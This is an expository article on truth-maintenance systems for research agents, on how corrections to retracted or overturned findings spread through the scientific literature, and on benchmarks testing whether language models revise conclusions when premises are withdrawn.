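A justification has the form (I, O, c), where I is its in-list, O is its out-list, and c is the statement it supports. The justification is valid when every node in I is IN and every node in O is OUT, and a valid justification makes c IN. If both lists are empty, c is a premise and is always IN.

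The out-list lets a system assume something by default. The catalyst agent can store A, the assumption that its thermocouple is accurate, with the justification ({}, {F}, A), where F is "the thermocouple has failed a check". A is then IN as long as F is OUT.

Suppose the agent makes three more assumptions in the same way: G, that the instrument measuring the product is accurate; M, that the microscope images are reliable; and P, that the chemical assay is accurate. Leaving out the entries in its log, which do not change, its records are:

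- T, the runs recorded at 300 degrees took place at 300: from A.
- D, catalyst Z is worse than X at 300: from T and G.
- C1, X is the best at 300: from T, G and D.
- C2, catalyst Y degrades with use: from T and G, and separately from M.
- C3, the raw material is as pure as its label states: from P.
- C4, the model that predicts output from temperature: from T and G.

Every node except F starts IN. When the agent finds that the thermocouple reads 40 degrees high, it adds F as a premise. That invalidates the only justification for A, so A goes OUT. The system follows the links forward from A and turns T, D, C1 and C4 OUT. C2 loses one justification but stays IN because of M, and the search never reaches C3. The rejection of Z also comes up for review, because it has its own node.

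The system deletes nothing when it relabels. If the failed check turns out to be a mistake, the agent removes the justification for F. A then goes back IN, and so do the four conclusions, without the agent rederiving them.

### Support that runs in a circle

Doyle defines an acceptable labelling, or legal state, by two conditions. Every node with a valid justification must be IN, and every IN node must have well-founded support, meaning a non-circular argument built from valid justifications. The foundations view requires this kind of argument.

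Well-founded support matters when conclusions support each other. Suppose the agent notices that the model in C4 predicts X to be the best catalyst at 300 degrees, and records C4 as another reason to believe C1. Because the model picks the right catalyst, the agent also records C1 as a reason to trust C4. After A fails, C1 and C4 are supported only by each other. If both stayed IN, each would still have a valid justification, but so would any two false claims recorded as reasons for each other. Neither C1 nor C4 has an argument that starts from evidence, so both must go OUT.

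Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes a simple relabelling procedure that follows the links forward from a withdrawn assumption and leaves a node unchanged if it has another justification. This procedure would wrongly leave C1 IN because of its justification from C4, and then leave C4 IN because of C1. Using two passes fixes the problem. The first pass marks every node downstream of A as undecided, including C2. The second turns a node IN only when it finds a justification that depends on nothing undecided. C2 comes back IN through M, but C1 and C4 cannot, because each depends on the other.

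Out-lists cause a different problem, because some sets of justifications allow no legal state and others allow several. The justification ({}, {p}, p) allows none. If p is OUT, the justification is valid, so p should be IN, but making p IN invalidates the justification. The pair ({}, {p}, q) and ({}, {q}, p) allows two states, one with only p IN and one with only q IN. When several states are legal, the 1979 system approximately minimizes changes to the previous labelling.

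### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

In the thermocouple example so far, the agent knew that A had failed. A real calibration check shows only that two instruments disagree. Suppose the reference thermometer reads 260 degrees and the thermocouple reads 300. Let B be the assumption that the reference is accurate. The agent reports that A and B together lead to a contradiction, and the system must withdraw one of them.

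The simplest approach, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent step first. In an example from Shapiro, a program has stored 100 statements when the 101st reveals a contradiction. It withdraws the 100th, then the 99th, and so on until the contradiction disappears. The catalyst agent has relied on its thermocouple from the beginning, so it might withdraw two weeks of sound work before reaching A. Stallman and Sussman's alternative, dependency-directed backtracking, traces the justifications back from the contradiction and considers withdrawing only the assumptions they lead to. Here those are A and B, so it leaves G, M and P alone.

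The program also stores the combination that failed so that it won't be tried again. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) uses a puzzle to show how much calculation dependency records save. The puzzle has three unknowns, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. Each value requires a slow calculation. The results for x and y must differ, and so must those for y and z. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, partly because it tries another value of z when the clash is between x and y. With dependency records the program needs only 6, one for each value of each unknown.

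Suppose the system chooses to retract A. It turns A OUT by giving F a justification that has B on its in-list. If the agent later finds that the reference thermometer was faulty, B goes OUT, F loses its support, and A and C1 come back. A therefore stays OUT only as long as the reason for doubting the thermocouple holds. De Kleer points out that this kind of recovery restores conclusions the program had already reached, but not those it was about to reach when the contradiction stopped it. To reach those, the program has to find out where it left off or repeat some of its work.

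The dependency records do not show whether A or B is wrong. Shapiro considered withdrawing whichever assumption causes the fewest other losses, following the preference for small changes in belief revision theory, but knew of no working system that did this. That rule would keep A, the assumption that the faulty thermocouple is accurate, because four conclusions depend on A and none on B. SNeBR, a system Shapiro helped develop, lists the suspect assumptions and lets the user choose. A research agent could instead take another measurement, for example by comparing both instruments with a third.

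Backtracking in the 1979 system can withdraw only default assumptions, not premises. If the agent had entered both instruments' accuracy as premises, the system would have left the contradiction in place.

### Labels that list the assumptions

The 1979 system keeps one labelling at a time. To compare what follows if the thermocouple is right with what follows if the reference is right, the agent would have to relabel its records each time it switched. De Kleer ran into this limitation while writing circuit-analysis programs, which constantly need to compare incompatible hypotheses, so he designed a different kind of system.

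In this assumption-based system, a node's label is a list of sets of assumptions, each of which is enough to support the node. The label of C2 is {A, G}, {M}, because C2 holds if the thermocouple and the product measurements are accurate, or if the microscope images are reliable. The label contains only minimal sets, so it leaves out {A, G, M}, which contains {M}. To check whether a conclusion currently holds, the agent looks in the conclusion's label for at least one set whose assumptions it accepts in full.

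A nogood is a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction. Any set that contains a nogood is also inconsistent, so the system stores only the smallest nogoods and removes from each label any set that contains one.

When the agent adds a justification, the system takes one set from the label of each node on the in-list and merges them. It does this for every possible combination, then discards the inconsistent and non-minimal results. In an example from de Kleer, with the assumptions renamed 1 to 5, one statement has the label {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and another has {1, 3}, {4, 5}. The set {1, 2, 5} is a nogood. A conclusion drawn from both statements has four candidate sets:

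- {1, 2, 3}, which the system keeps.
- {1, 2, 4, 5}, which it discards because it contains the nogood.
- {1, 2, 3, 4}, which it discards because it contains {1, 2, 3}.
- {2, 3, 4, 5}, which it keeps.

If the label has changed, the system updates the nodes that depend on it, and continues until no more labels change.

In the catalyst example, the disagreement between the instruments makes {A, B} a nogood. No label in the agent's records changes, because no set in those labels contains both A and B. The agent can now consider A and B separately. If it accepts A along with G, M and P, C1 holds. If it accepts B instead of A, C2 and C3 hold but C1 does not. Once the agent is certain of B and enters it as a premise, the nogood shrinks to {A}, and the system removes every set that contains A. The table shows the result in both systems.

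| Node | IN or OUT before | IN or OUT after A fails | Assumption sets before | Assumption sets after A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thermocouple accurate | IN | OUT | {A} | None |
| T: runs took place at 300 | IN | OUT | {A} | None |
| D: Z worse than X at 300 | IN | OUT | {A, G} | None |
| C1: X best at 300 | IN | OUT | {A, G} | None |
| C2: Y degrades | IN | IN | {A, G}, {M} | {M} |
| C3: raw material pure | IN | IN | {P} | {P} |
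| C4: temperature model | IN | OUT | {A, G} | None |

Both systems reopen the same conclusions, but the assumption sets contain more information. C2 stays IN after A is ruled out, but its label shows that it now depends only on the microscope. Before anything fails, the agent can also see that D, C1 and C4 would all lose their support if A failed, which is a good reason to calibrate the thermocouple early. Circular support needs no special treatment, because ruling out A leaves C1 and C4 with no assumption sets to pass to each other.

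Ruling out A completely is hard to reverse. To remove a nogood, the system must restore everything the nogood had excluded, which can affect every label. De Kleer advises against removing nogoods. Unless the agent is sure the thermocouple is at fault, it is better off keeping {A, B} as the nogood and working from a set of assumptions that leaves out A.

### The cost of labelling and revising

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, which is 1,024 for 10 assumptions and a 302-digit number for 1,000. De Kleer still considered the system practical with 1,000 assumptions because it never has to list every set. It stores only minimal sets, and a small nogood can rule out many sets at once. For example, the nogood {A, B} excludes every set that contains both A and B, which is a quarter of all possible sets.

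McAllester is less optimistic, pointing out that labels can grow exponentially even in simple networks. Suppose a conclusion requires ten findings, and two independent methods support each finding. Any choice of one method per finding is enough, so the conclusion's label contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets. With 20 findings, it contains more than a million. The conclusions with the most alternative support can therefore require the most computation to label. If the agent only needs to check whether the conclusion holds under one set of assumptions, it can use a method McAllester describes, whose running time is proportional to the size of the network. Computing the full labels is worthwhile when they stay small and the agent needs to check many sets of assumptions.

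In the 1979 system, out-lists can make relabelling very hard. When two nodes are on each other's out-lists, exactly one of them can be IN. With n such pairs, there are 2ⁿ possible settings, and self-defeating justifications like ({}, {p}, p), with extra conditions added, can forbid any chosen combination. Finding a legal state is then at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many statements so that a list of conditions holds. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case. The catalyst agent avoids this difficulty because it uses out-lists only for simple defaults and has no loops among them.

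In *Toward Rational Planning and Replanning*, Doyle (1996) criticised these systems, including the 1979 one, for revising beliefs without assessing whether a revision is worth the effort. A system may reconsider every item it holds even when very few will change, which is manageable with a small collection of beliefs but not with a very large plan. The redesigned system divides its records into sections that it can update separately. By default, it stores a new reason, adds the immediate conclusion and stops there until the reasoning program requests more.

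Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, proposed deliberately leaving some conclusions out of date. When a conclusion changes more often than it is used, they suggest checking its support just before use, and only if acting on an unsupported conclusion would be risky enough.

Relabelling a few thousand notes with simple justifications takes a research agent much less effort than the work that follows, such as rerunning experiments or reanalysing data, so it makes sense to update all the labels at once and then decide which conclusions to re-examine first. The catalyst agent should start with C4, because it uses that model to choose every new run. If the project has moved on to a different reaction, the agent may never need to measure again which catalyst was best at 300 degrees, and C1 can stay OUT.

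### What the agent has to supply

A truth-maintenance system can find every conclusion that depends on an assumption if the agent recorded the dependencies correctly. If the agent had recorded C1 as following directly from the log, without mentioning A, C1 would stay IN after the thermocouple failed, and nothing in the network would reveal the omission. Doyle acknowledges that a recorded reason can leave out some of its assumptions, and notes that the older systems enforce such reasons anyway.

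The wording of the records also matters. De Kleer stresses that the reasoning program must use one node for each distinct statement, however many times it derives that statement. An agent that keeps its notes in ordinary prose can easily break this rule. If it writes "the thermocouple is accurate" in one note and "the temperature sensor can be trusted" in another, it has created two unrelated records, and withdrawing one would leave everything that rests on the other untouched.

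The agent must also report which assumptions conflict, and eventually which one has failed, because the system cannot infer this from the symbols. These systems also cannot express partial damage. A one-degree error might leave the ranking of catalysts intact while a 40-degree error changes it, but "the thermocouple is accurate" would go OUT in both cases. If the corrected data still support C1, the agent has to add a new justification to bring it back IN.

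Circuit diagnosis meets most of these requirements. De Kleer describes an early fault-finding program that had a model of how each component should behave and assumed, separately for each one, that it worked. The program used the models to predict the circuit's behavior, so it could record the dependencies as it calculated. When predictions from different measurements conflicted, at least one of the components behind them had to be faulty. The assumptions can be read from the circuit diagram, one for each part. The catalyst laboratory has no such diagram, and its conclusions also depend on the purity of the gas, the age of the seals and many other things that nobody would think to list.

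In 1990 McAllester named the main practical uses of truth maintenance as fault diagnosis, search problems and qualitative simulation, which predicts a device's behaviour in broad terms. Truth maintenance did less well where people had to write the dependencies themselves. Many commercial packages for building expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists, included a truth-maintenance system. Doyle reports that these systems went unused too often, and attributes this to the burden of encoding, as reasons, everything that might change. Language models can now draft such records from ordinary prose, and some recent memory systems and research ledgers for AI agents use them this way. This reduces the labour, but a model, like a person, will leave out any assumption it overlooks.

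## What happens in the scientific literature after a premise is overturned

Scientific papers also build conclusions on earlier conclusions, but no program relabels the later ones when an earlier one fails. The people who relied on it have to learn of the failure, work out what it affects and revise their own papers. How often they do so is a useful baseline for research agents, although an agent builds largely on its own work and scientists often build on the work of strangers.

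Retractions give the clearest evidence, because a journal that retracts a paper is telling readers to stop relying on it. The effects are easiest to follow in medicine, where systematic reviews collect the studies on a question by a stated method and meta-analyses combine their results into one estimate. A meta-analysis lists its trials, so anyone can remove a retracted one and recalculate the estimate.

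### Medical reviews without their retracted trials

In the VITALITY project, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 1,330 retracted randomised trials. Of these, 312 had been included in 4,095 meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. The researchers could reproduce the published result exactly for 3,902 of the meta-analyses, and they recalculated each of these without the retracted trials.

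| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Roughly four in five results therefore kept both their direction and their significance. Rejecting every meta-analysis that included a retracted trial would mostly discard results that still held, but ignoring the retractions would leave about a fifth of the results out of date. Recalculating each meta-analysis is the only way to tell which results changed.

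Most results survived because other evidence supported them. In the typical affected meta-analysis, about one trial in six had been retracted. Smaller meta-analyses were more likely to change direction, with odds 2.6 times as high for those with 10 trials as for those with 20 or more. A single unreliable trial can still distort many results if many reviews include it. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, which contained fabricated data. Removing it altered more than half of the analyses in 22 meta-analyses, and 87% of the altered estimates no longer favoured the drug.

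In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so there was nothing left to recalculate. VITALITY counted these as changes in both direction and significance, and they probably make up much of the 3.9%. The retractions removed all the support for these meta-analyses' conclusions but did not show that the conclusions were false.

Xu and colleagues then judged that 218 meta-analyses, from 68 reviews, had changed enough to alter the conclusion, and found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on those reviews. The advice in those documents was not necessarily wrong. For example, one guideline on nausea after surgery relied on a review in which the comparison between two drugs, droperidol and granisetron, changed direction once 16 of its 19 trials were removed, but the guideline had not used that comparison. It had, however, described the safety of anti-nausea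 drugs as well established by meta-analyses, and the same review's evidence on whether droperidol causes dizziness came from eight trials, all since retracted.

### Few reviews correct themselves

Of 196 systematic reviews that included a trial before its retraction, nine (5%) later corrected or retracted their results. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* and call the problem a "measurable propagation failure". The rate was similar for guidelines, at two out of 43.

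Many authors don't know when a study they cite has been discredited. In VITALITY, 38% of the affected reviews came out after at least one of their trials had already lost its standing. For *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre sent almost 250,000 emails to researchers who had cited retracted papers. Among the 15,667 who answered a survey question, 81% had not known about any of the retractions listed in the email. Over the following year, the emails had no detectable effect on citations of those papers, compared with retracted papers whose citing authors got no email. This tests the notices only indirectly, since new citations can come from people who never received one.

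In a smaller experiment, researchers emailed the people who wrote 86 reviews and guidelines that cited any of 27 retracted trials, most of them relevant to osteoporosis. Each email listed the retracted trials and attached a copy of the recipient's paper with those trials highlighted. About half replied. A year later, Bakker and colleagues report, 89% had published no correction. Authors were not measurably more likely to act when the researchers had judged beforehand that their paper's findings would change.

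These authors knew which premise had failed and could see where their paper used it, yet most did not reassess the conclusion. Belief perseverance may have played a part, but several gave more ordinary reasons: the paper was too old, the retraction had come after publication, or they had no resources for a new analysis.

Late retractions leave more work to correct, because other papers have had longer to build on the retracted one, and the researchers who wrote them have moved on to other projects. Brown, Bakker and Theis-Mahon (2022), in *Retracted publications in pharmacy systematic reviews*, traced 1,396 retracted pharmacy papers and found 283 of them in systematic reviews. Those 283 had stood for an average of 7.0 years before retraction, compared with 3.2 years for the others.

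### Why a citation is a poor dependency record

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, in which biomedical papers cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. They searched the surrounding text for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", and the reference list for the retraction notice. Only 722 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, found a similar share in microRNA biomarker research, where 19 of 478 later citing articles (4.0%) mentioned the retraction.

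Notorious papers are an exception. Hsiao and Schneider tabulate earlier counts, including one for Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism. The share of citations that acknowledged its retraction rose from 38% in 2005–2010 to 72% in 2011–2018, after the journal had retracted it in full. Publicity seems to reach authors better than a notice on a journal's website does.

The 94% figure measures missing warnings, not conclusions that have lost their support. Shepperd and Yousefi (2023), in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, use a scheme with four reasons for citing a paper: to support an argument, to supply data, to show which group of researchers one belongs to, and to give or seek credit. They expect retraction to matter most for the first two. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, only 14 of the 478 citing articles used the retracted paper in their methods,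 and one of those used its data in a new analysis. Most of the rest mentioned it in an introduction or a discussion, where deleting the sentence might not change the article's conclusions.

A list of the papers that cite a retracted paper also leaves out some that rely on it. In a case that Hsiao and Schneider describe, 35 papers repeated the methods or results of one retracted paper, and 161 further papers cited those 35. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. These 23 papers are in the same position as C4 in the thermocouple example.

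Even a retraction can be hard to interpret. A journal may retract a paper for plagiarism, in which case the finding could still be sound. Shepperd and Yousefi found that 56% of retracted computer science papers came with little or no information about the reason, compared with 26% in other fields. A reader who learns of such a retraction can't tell from it whether the result has lost its support.

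When a replication fails, the original paper usually stays in the literature without any label noting the failure. Paul von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one lowered later citations by only 5% to 9%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that 12% of later citations to findings that had failed to replicate acknowledged the failure.

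### Misidentified cells

A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories grow indefinitely and share with one another. Sometimes a vial contains different cells from those named on its label, often because a fast-growing line has taken over the culture. The contaminant is usually HeLa, a cervical cancer line from 1951. According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (2026), Stanley Gartler showed in 1967 that HeLa had replaced 18 supposedly different lines, and he was met with disbelief and resentment.

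Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how much published work relies on such mistakes. They found 32,755 articles reporting research on 451 misidentified cell lines for which no genuine stock is known. Other papers had cited those articles more than 500,000 times.

They also traced a few cell lines in detail. Researchers established ALVA-31 in 1993 as a new prostate cancer line, and in 2001 others found that it was identical to an existing one, PC-3. Of the 56 articles that referred to ALVA-31, 22 appeared after that discovery. Twenty of the 22 used the cells, and only two mentioned the problem. One group repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 to check that a result did not depend on the type of cell. Because the two lines were the same, the repeat did not provide independent support for the result.

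The damage from a misidentified cell line varies a great deal. ALVA-31 did come from a prostate cancer, so some conclusions about prostate cancer may survive the correction. A set of supposed thymus cells turned out to come from a liver cancer, which is a much more serious problem for thymus research. Someone has to read each paper to assess the damage, and the papers are hard to find. Many articles name their cells only in the full text, which the databases do not search, and some lines have names like "WISH" that match unrelated papers. Horbach and Halffman estimate that up to 10% of their own set are false matches, and they warn that the set cannot be used to identify individual bad papers.

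Later work suggests that the problem has continued. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines*, which covers a cancer of the upper throat, reports that publications using lines contaminated with HeLa, and citations to them, kept rising after the official warning. *Cell line authentication* describes three years of checks on submitted manuscripts, which found that 216 of 4,138 human cell lines (5.2%) were misidentified. Such checks keep new errors out of the literature but do not correct papers already published.

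### Candidate genes for depression

Starting in the 1990s, researchers looked for genes behind depression by choosing a gene on biological grounds and testing whether people with a particular variant of it were depressed more often. The best-known of these genes affects how the brain handles serotonin. A paper from the early 2000s reported that one variant of this gene made stressful events more likely to lead to depression, and by July 2018 other papers had cited it more than 8,000 times.

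Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence for any of them, alone or in combination with stress, abuse or poverty. As a group, the 18 were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. Earlier studies had been far too small. In a review of gene-environment studies from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345 people, but detecting even the strongest effect known in 2018 would take about 34,000.

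The failure extends beyond those 18 genes. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2022 review, counts more than 1,500 studies of over 200 candidate genes. The new data directly contradict the old claims about the genes that Border and colleagues tested, and undercut claims about the others by showing that studies of this size produce positive results where there is probably no effect.

Geneticists had largely abandoned candidate-gene studies before the 2019 result, but at least some of the summaries that outsiders read kept repeating the old findings. Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon (2019), in *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete*, describe a common belief in their field that nearly all the candidate hypotheses for psychiatric disorders were wrong. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a candidate-gene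 study from 2023, cites the 2019 result and supports the move away from its own method. But *Biological, Psychological, and Social Determinants of Depression*, a broad review from December 2021, still listed among its key points links between depression and various gene variants, including variants of BDNF, one of the 18 genes. No journal had to retract the original papers, so their readers would see no warning.

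### A sign error in protein structures

Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute used X-ray crystallography to work out the shapes of proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. This method infers a molecule's structure from how its crystals scatter X-rays. Small differences between paired measurements help show whether a structure or its mirror image is correct.

In 2006 a group in Zurich published the structure of a related protein that was hard to reconcile with Chang's. Chang's team went back to its data and found that an in-house program had swapped the members of each pair, which reversed the sign of the differences. The team had used the same program for several structures, so all of them had the wrong handedness. It retracted five papers and, in 2007, published corrected structures.

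This is very close to what the thermocouple case requires. The team identified the faulty component, listed every result that depended on it, withdrew those results together and reused the measurements, which were still good. The correction was less complete elsewhere, because other groups had built models of related proteins on the retracted structures and had to trace the consequences themselves.

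### Starch solutions without Boldt's trials

Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that hospitals used to restore blood volume in very ill patients. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, published many trials that favoured it. In early 2011, the editors of more than a dozen journals jointly listed nearly 90 of his papers for retraction because the studies lacked ethical approval.

Two years later, Ryan Zarychanski and colleagues published a meta-analysis of starch in the medical journal *JAMA*. Across all eligible trials, patients given starch had a 7% higher risk of death, with a confidence interval (0% to 14%) that barely included the possibility of no effect. Seven of the trials were Boldt's. Without them, the increase was 9% (2% to 17%), and the analysis also found more kidney failure.

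The seven trials covered only 590 of 10,880 patients, so removing them changed the estimate very little, but even a small change mattered because the result had been borderline. The team excluded the trials because journals had retracted later research by the investigator who ran them. A search for retracted papers alone could have missed these trials.

The situation was different for older reviews. In 2018, Wiedermann and Joannidis published an article on the same fluids, titled *The Boldt scandal still in need of action*.

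### Why some corrections spread

The four cases differ in how easily anyone could find the affected work and in what it took to repair it.

| Case | Finding the dependents | Who could revise them | What revision took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified cells | Only roughly, by searching for names | Authors of some 33,000 papers | Often new experiments with other cells |
| Candidate genes | Partly, by searching for genes | Authors of more than 1,500 studies | Much larger samples |
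| Protein structures | Every structure processed with one program | One laboratory | Reprocessing stored data |
| Starch trials | A list of trials with their authors | Any team writing a review | Recalculating without seven trials |

The retracted trials show that a correction may not spread even when someone has a list of the dependent conclusions and the authority to revise them. An ordinary systematic review has a list of its trials, named authors and a calculation that takes little time to repeat, yet only about one in 20 is corrected after one of its trials is retracted.

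In the two successful cases, the researchers also had an occasion to go back. A rival structure had publicly called Chang's results into question. Zarychanski's team was already writing a new review, so leaving out seven trials added little work, and the team did not have to reopen a finished paper of its own. Four cases cannot establish a cause, particularly when people remember them because they turned out so well or so badly, but the emails to review authors fit the same explanation. Those authors had the list and the authority, but most had no pressing reason to spend time on an old paper.

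Like Chang's laboratory, a research agent holds both the dependent conclusions and the data behind them. It can often repeat an analysis with less effort than a team of people would need. It still needs a record of which analyses used the faulty component, and something has to prompt it to check them.

### Language models as readers of retracted work

Research agents also take premises from the published literature, so they need to know which papers have been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether models have learned this from their training data. The test used 161 articles that had attracted a lot of public attention and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Three downloadable models, running without internet access, read each title and abstract and answered whether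 the article had been retracted.

| Model | Retracted articles recognised | Wrongly called not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 | 88% |

These retractions were famous, so the models would probably do worse on obscure ones. The reasons they gave for the retractions they recognised were usually partly or entirely wrong. When they missed one, they often answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if the question were only about that text.

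False alarms were rare. Thelwall put the same question about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. With full texts, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers, though almost as many queries produced no usable answer. With titles and abstracts alone, there were 28 false alarms. A low count does not by itself show that the models can recognise retractions, because a model that always answered "no" would raise no false alarms. But their answers were related to retraction status, since they reported retractions for 12% to 18% of the retracted articles and about 0.1% of the others. All three models also identified the same 14 retracted articles, when chance would predict fewer than one in common.

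Thelwall could not explain why the models missed so many retractions. The literature may be part of the reason. If about 94% of later citations in biomedicine don't mention the retraction, the scientific papers a model is trained on will mostly present a retracted finding as sound.

Web search can help a model avoid retracted papers only if the model checks their status. In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published a test of four research tools that search the literature, using questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none mentioned a retraction. After Consensus added retraction data from several sources, it cited five in a repeat of the test. The sample is small and the tools have had more than a year to change, but Consensus's improvement suggests that much of the problem was missing data, which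 a developer can supply without a better model.

Mo and colleagues note that programs can query the Retraction Watch database, which lists more than 55,000 retractions. An agent could check every source in its notes against the database once a day, which few human authors would do. The check would miss some retractions because databases disagree. Brown and colleagues cite a study of 144 retracted mental health papers on seven platforms, in which only 10 papers were marked as retracted on all seven. The check would also miss findings that were overturned without a retraction, such as those on candidate genes.

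The agent learns from a match only that a source has failed. It also has to know whether it used the paper as evidence or only mentioned it. Bakker and colleagues point to Epistemonikos, a database of health research that separates the studies a review includes in its analysis from those it cites elsewhere. An agent that recorded the same distinction in its notes could go straight to the conclusions that need rechecking.

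## Experiments that withdraw a premise in the prompt

After a research agent learns that a source or an instrument has failed, it must still judge what the remaining evidence supports. Several groups have tested this step in isolation by giving a language model a few premises and a question, changing the premises, and asking the question again. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to search notes or discover a hidden fault.

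### Early tests added premises

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a test called Belief-R from a task that psychologists use to study human reasoning. In one item, a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late. The prompt then adds a third premise. If that premise is "if the library stays open then she will study late in the library", the expected answer becomes "she may or may not", because a closed library would stop her. If the premise is instead that she will study late there if she has textbooks to read, the expected answer stays the same, because this only adds another reason to study there.

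The test covered about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo. Models that were good at changing their answers when they should tended to be bad at keeping answers that were still correct. The overall score was the average of the accuracies in these two cases. The best models scored only about 50%, which a model could also get by never changing its answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

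Some of the models' apparent failure to revise may come from reading the premises literally. The expected answers come from a majority of human annotators, who assumed that a closed library rules out studying there. In strict logic, neither extra premise cancels the original rule, so the student will study late in both versions, but a model that answers this way scores lower.

Belief-R never takes a premise away. *ReviseQA*, a 2025 benchmark by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, adds and removes facts and rules over several turns of conversation, and models often failed to update their conclusions to match. According to Park and colleagues, however, ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change. It therefore cannot detect a model that abandons a conclusion whenever that conclusion loses any of its support.

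### Withdrawing one reason and leaving another

Park and colleagues designed their experiment to catch that error. The model first reads the premises and answers a question. The researchers then withdraw one or more premises, with a message such as "Withdraw the statement 'B has priority'", and repeat the question. The original premises and the model's first answer stay in the conversation. Each problem has one version in which the withdrawal changes the right answer and one in which it does not.

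They used four tasks:

- Priority: choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score.
- bAbI: work out where someone is from reports of their movements. If Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the second report puts her back in the kitchen, but withdrawing the first changes nothing.
- FOLIO: decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown, given a few premises in everyday English.
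- ProofWriter: make the same decision from a list of simple facts and rules, which sometimes allow several independent derivations. The researchers withdrew three items at a time, leaving a derivation intact in one version and breaking all of them in the other.

All ten models have open weights and between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy when they answered immediately and when they wrote a short reason before the second answer.

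| Task | First answer | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The Priority task gives the clearest result because the first question was so easy for the models. Their accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7% when the answer should have stayed the same, but was 93.1% when it should have changed.

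The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model can get every case right where the answer should change by disqualifying the candidate who lost priority and comparing only the other two. The same method fails every time the answer should stay the same. OLMo-3-7B, one of the ten models, came very close to this pattern, scoring 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay.

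Park and colleagues selected one problem because models made many errors on it. Candidate S has priority and a score of 837, X has 774 and U has 701. When S loses priority, it is still the right choice because it has the highest score. All five models they examined chose X when they answered immediately. When the models had to give a reason first, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B compared all three scores and chose S. Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B correctly stated that the highest score now decides, but then wrote that X had the highest score, at 774.

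Results on the Priority task varied widely between models. When the answer should have stayed the same, Qwen3-32B was right 97.8% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than both, scored 91.1%, so size alone does not explain the differences.

FOLIO shows a similar gap, and a different shortcut could produce it. Whenever a FOLIO answer should change, the right new answer is "Unknown", so a model that says "Unknown" after any withdrawal will do well on those items and badly on the rest. The FOLIO figures are also less certain than 500 test pairs would suggest, because the researchers made the pairs from only 24 original problems by renaming people and things, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

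When the answer should have stayed the same, writing a reason first helped on every task, by 13 to 28 percentage points, but it didn't help every model. On the Priority task, it raised Qwen3-14B's score from 17.1% to 97.5%, but Mistral-7B's only from 5.4% to 9.0%.

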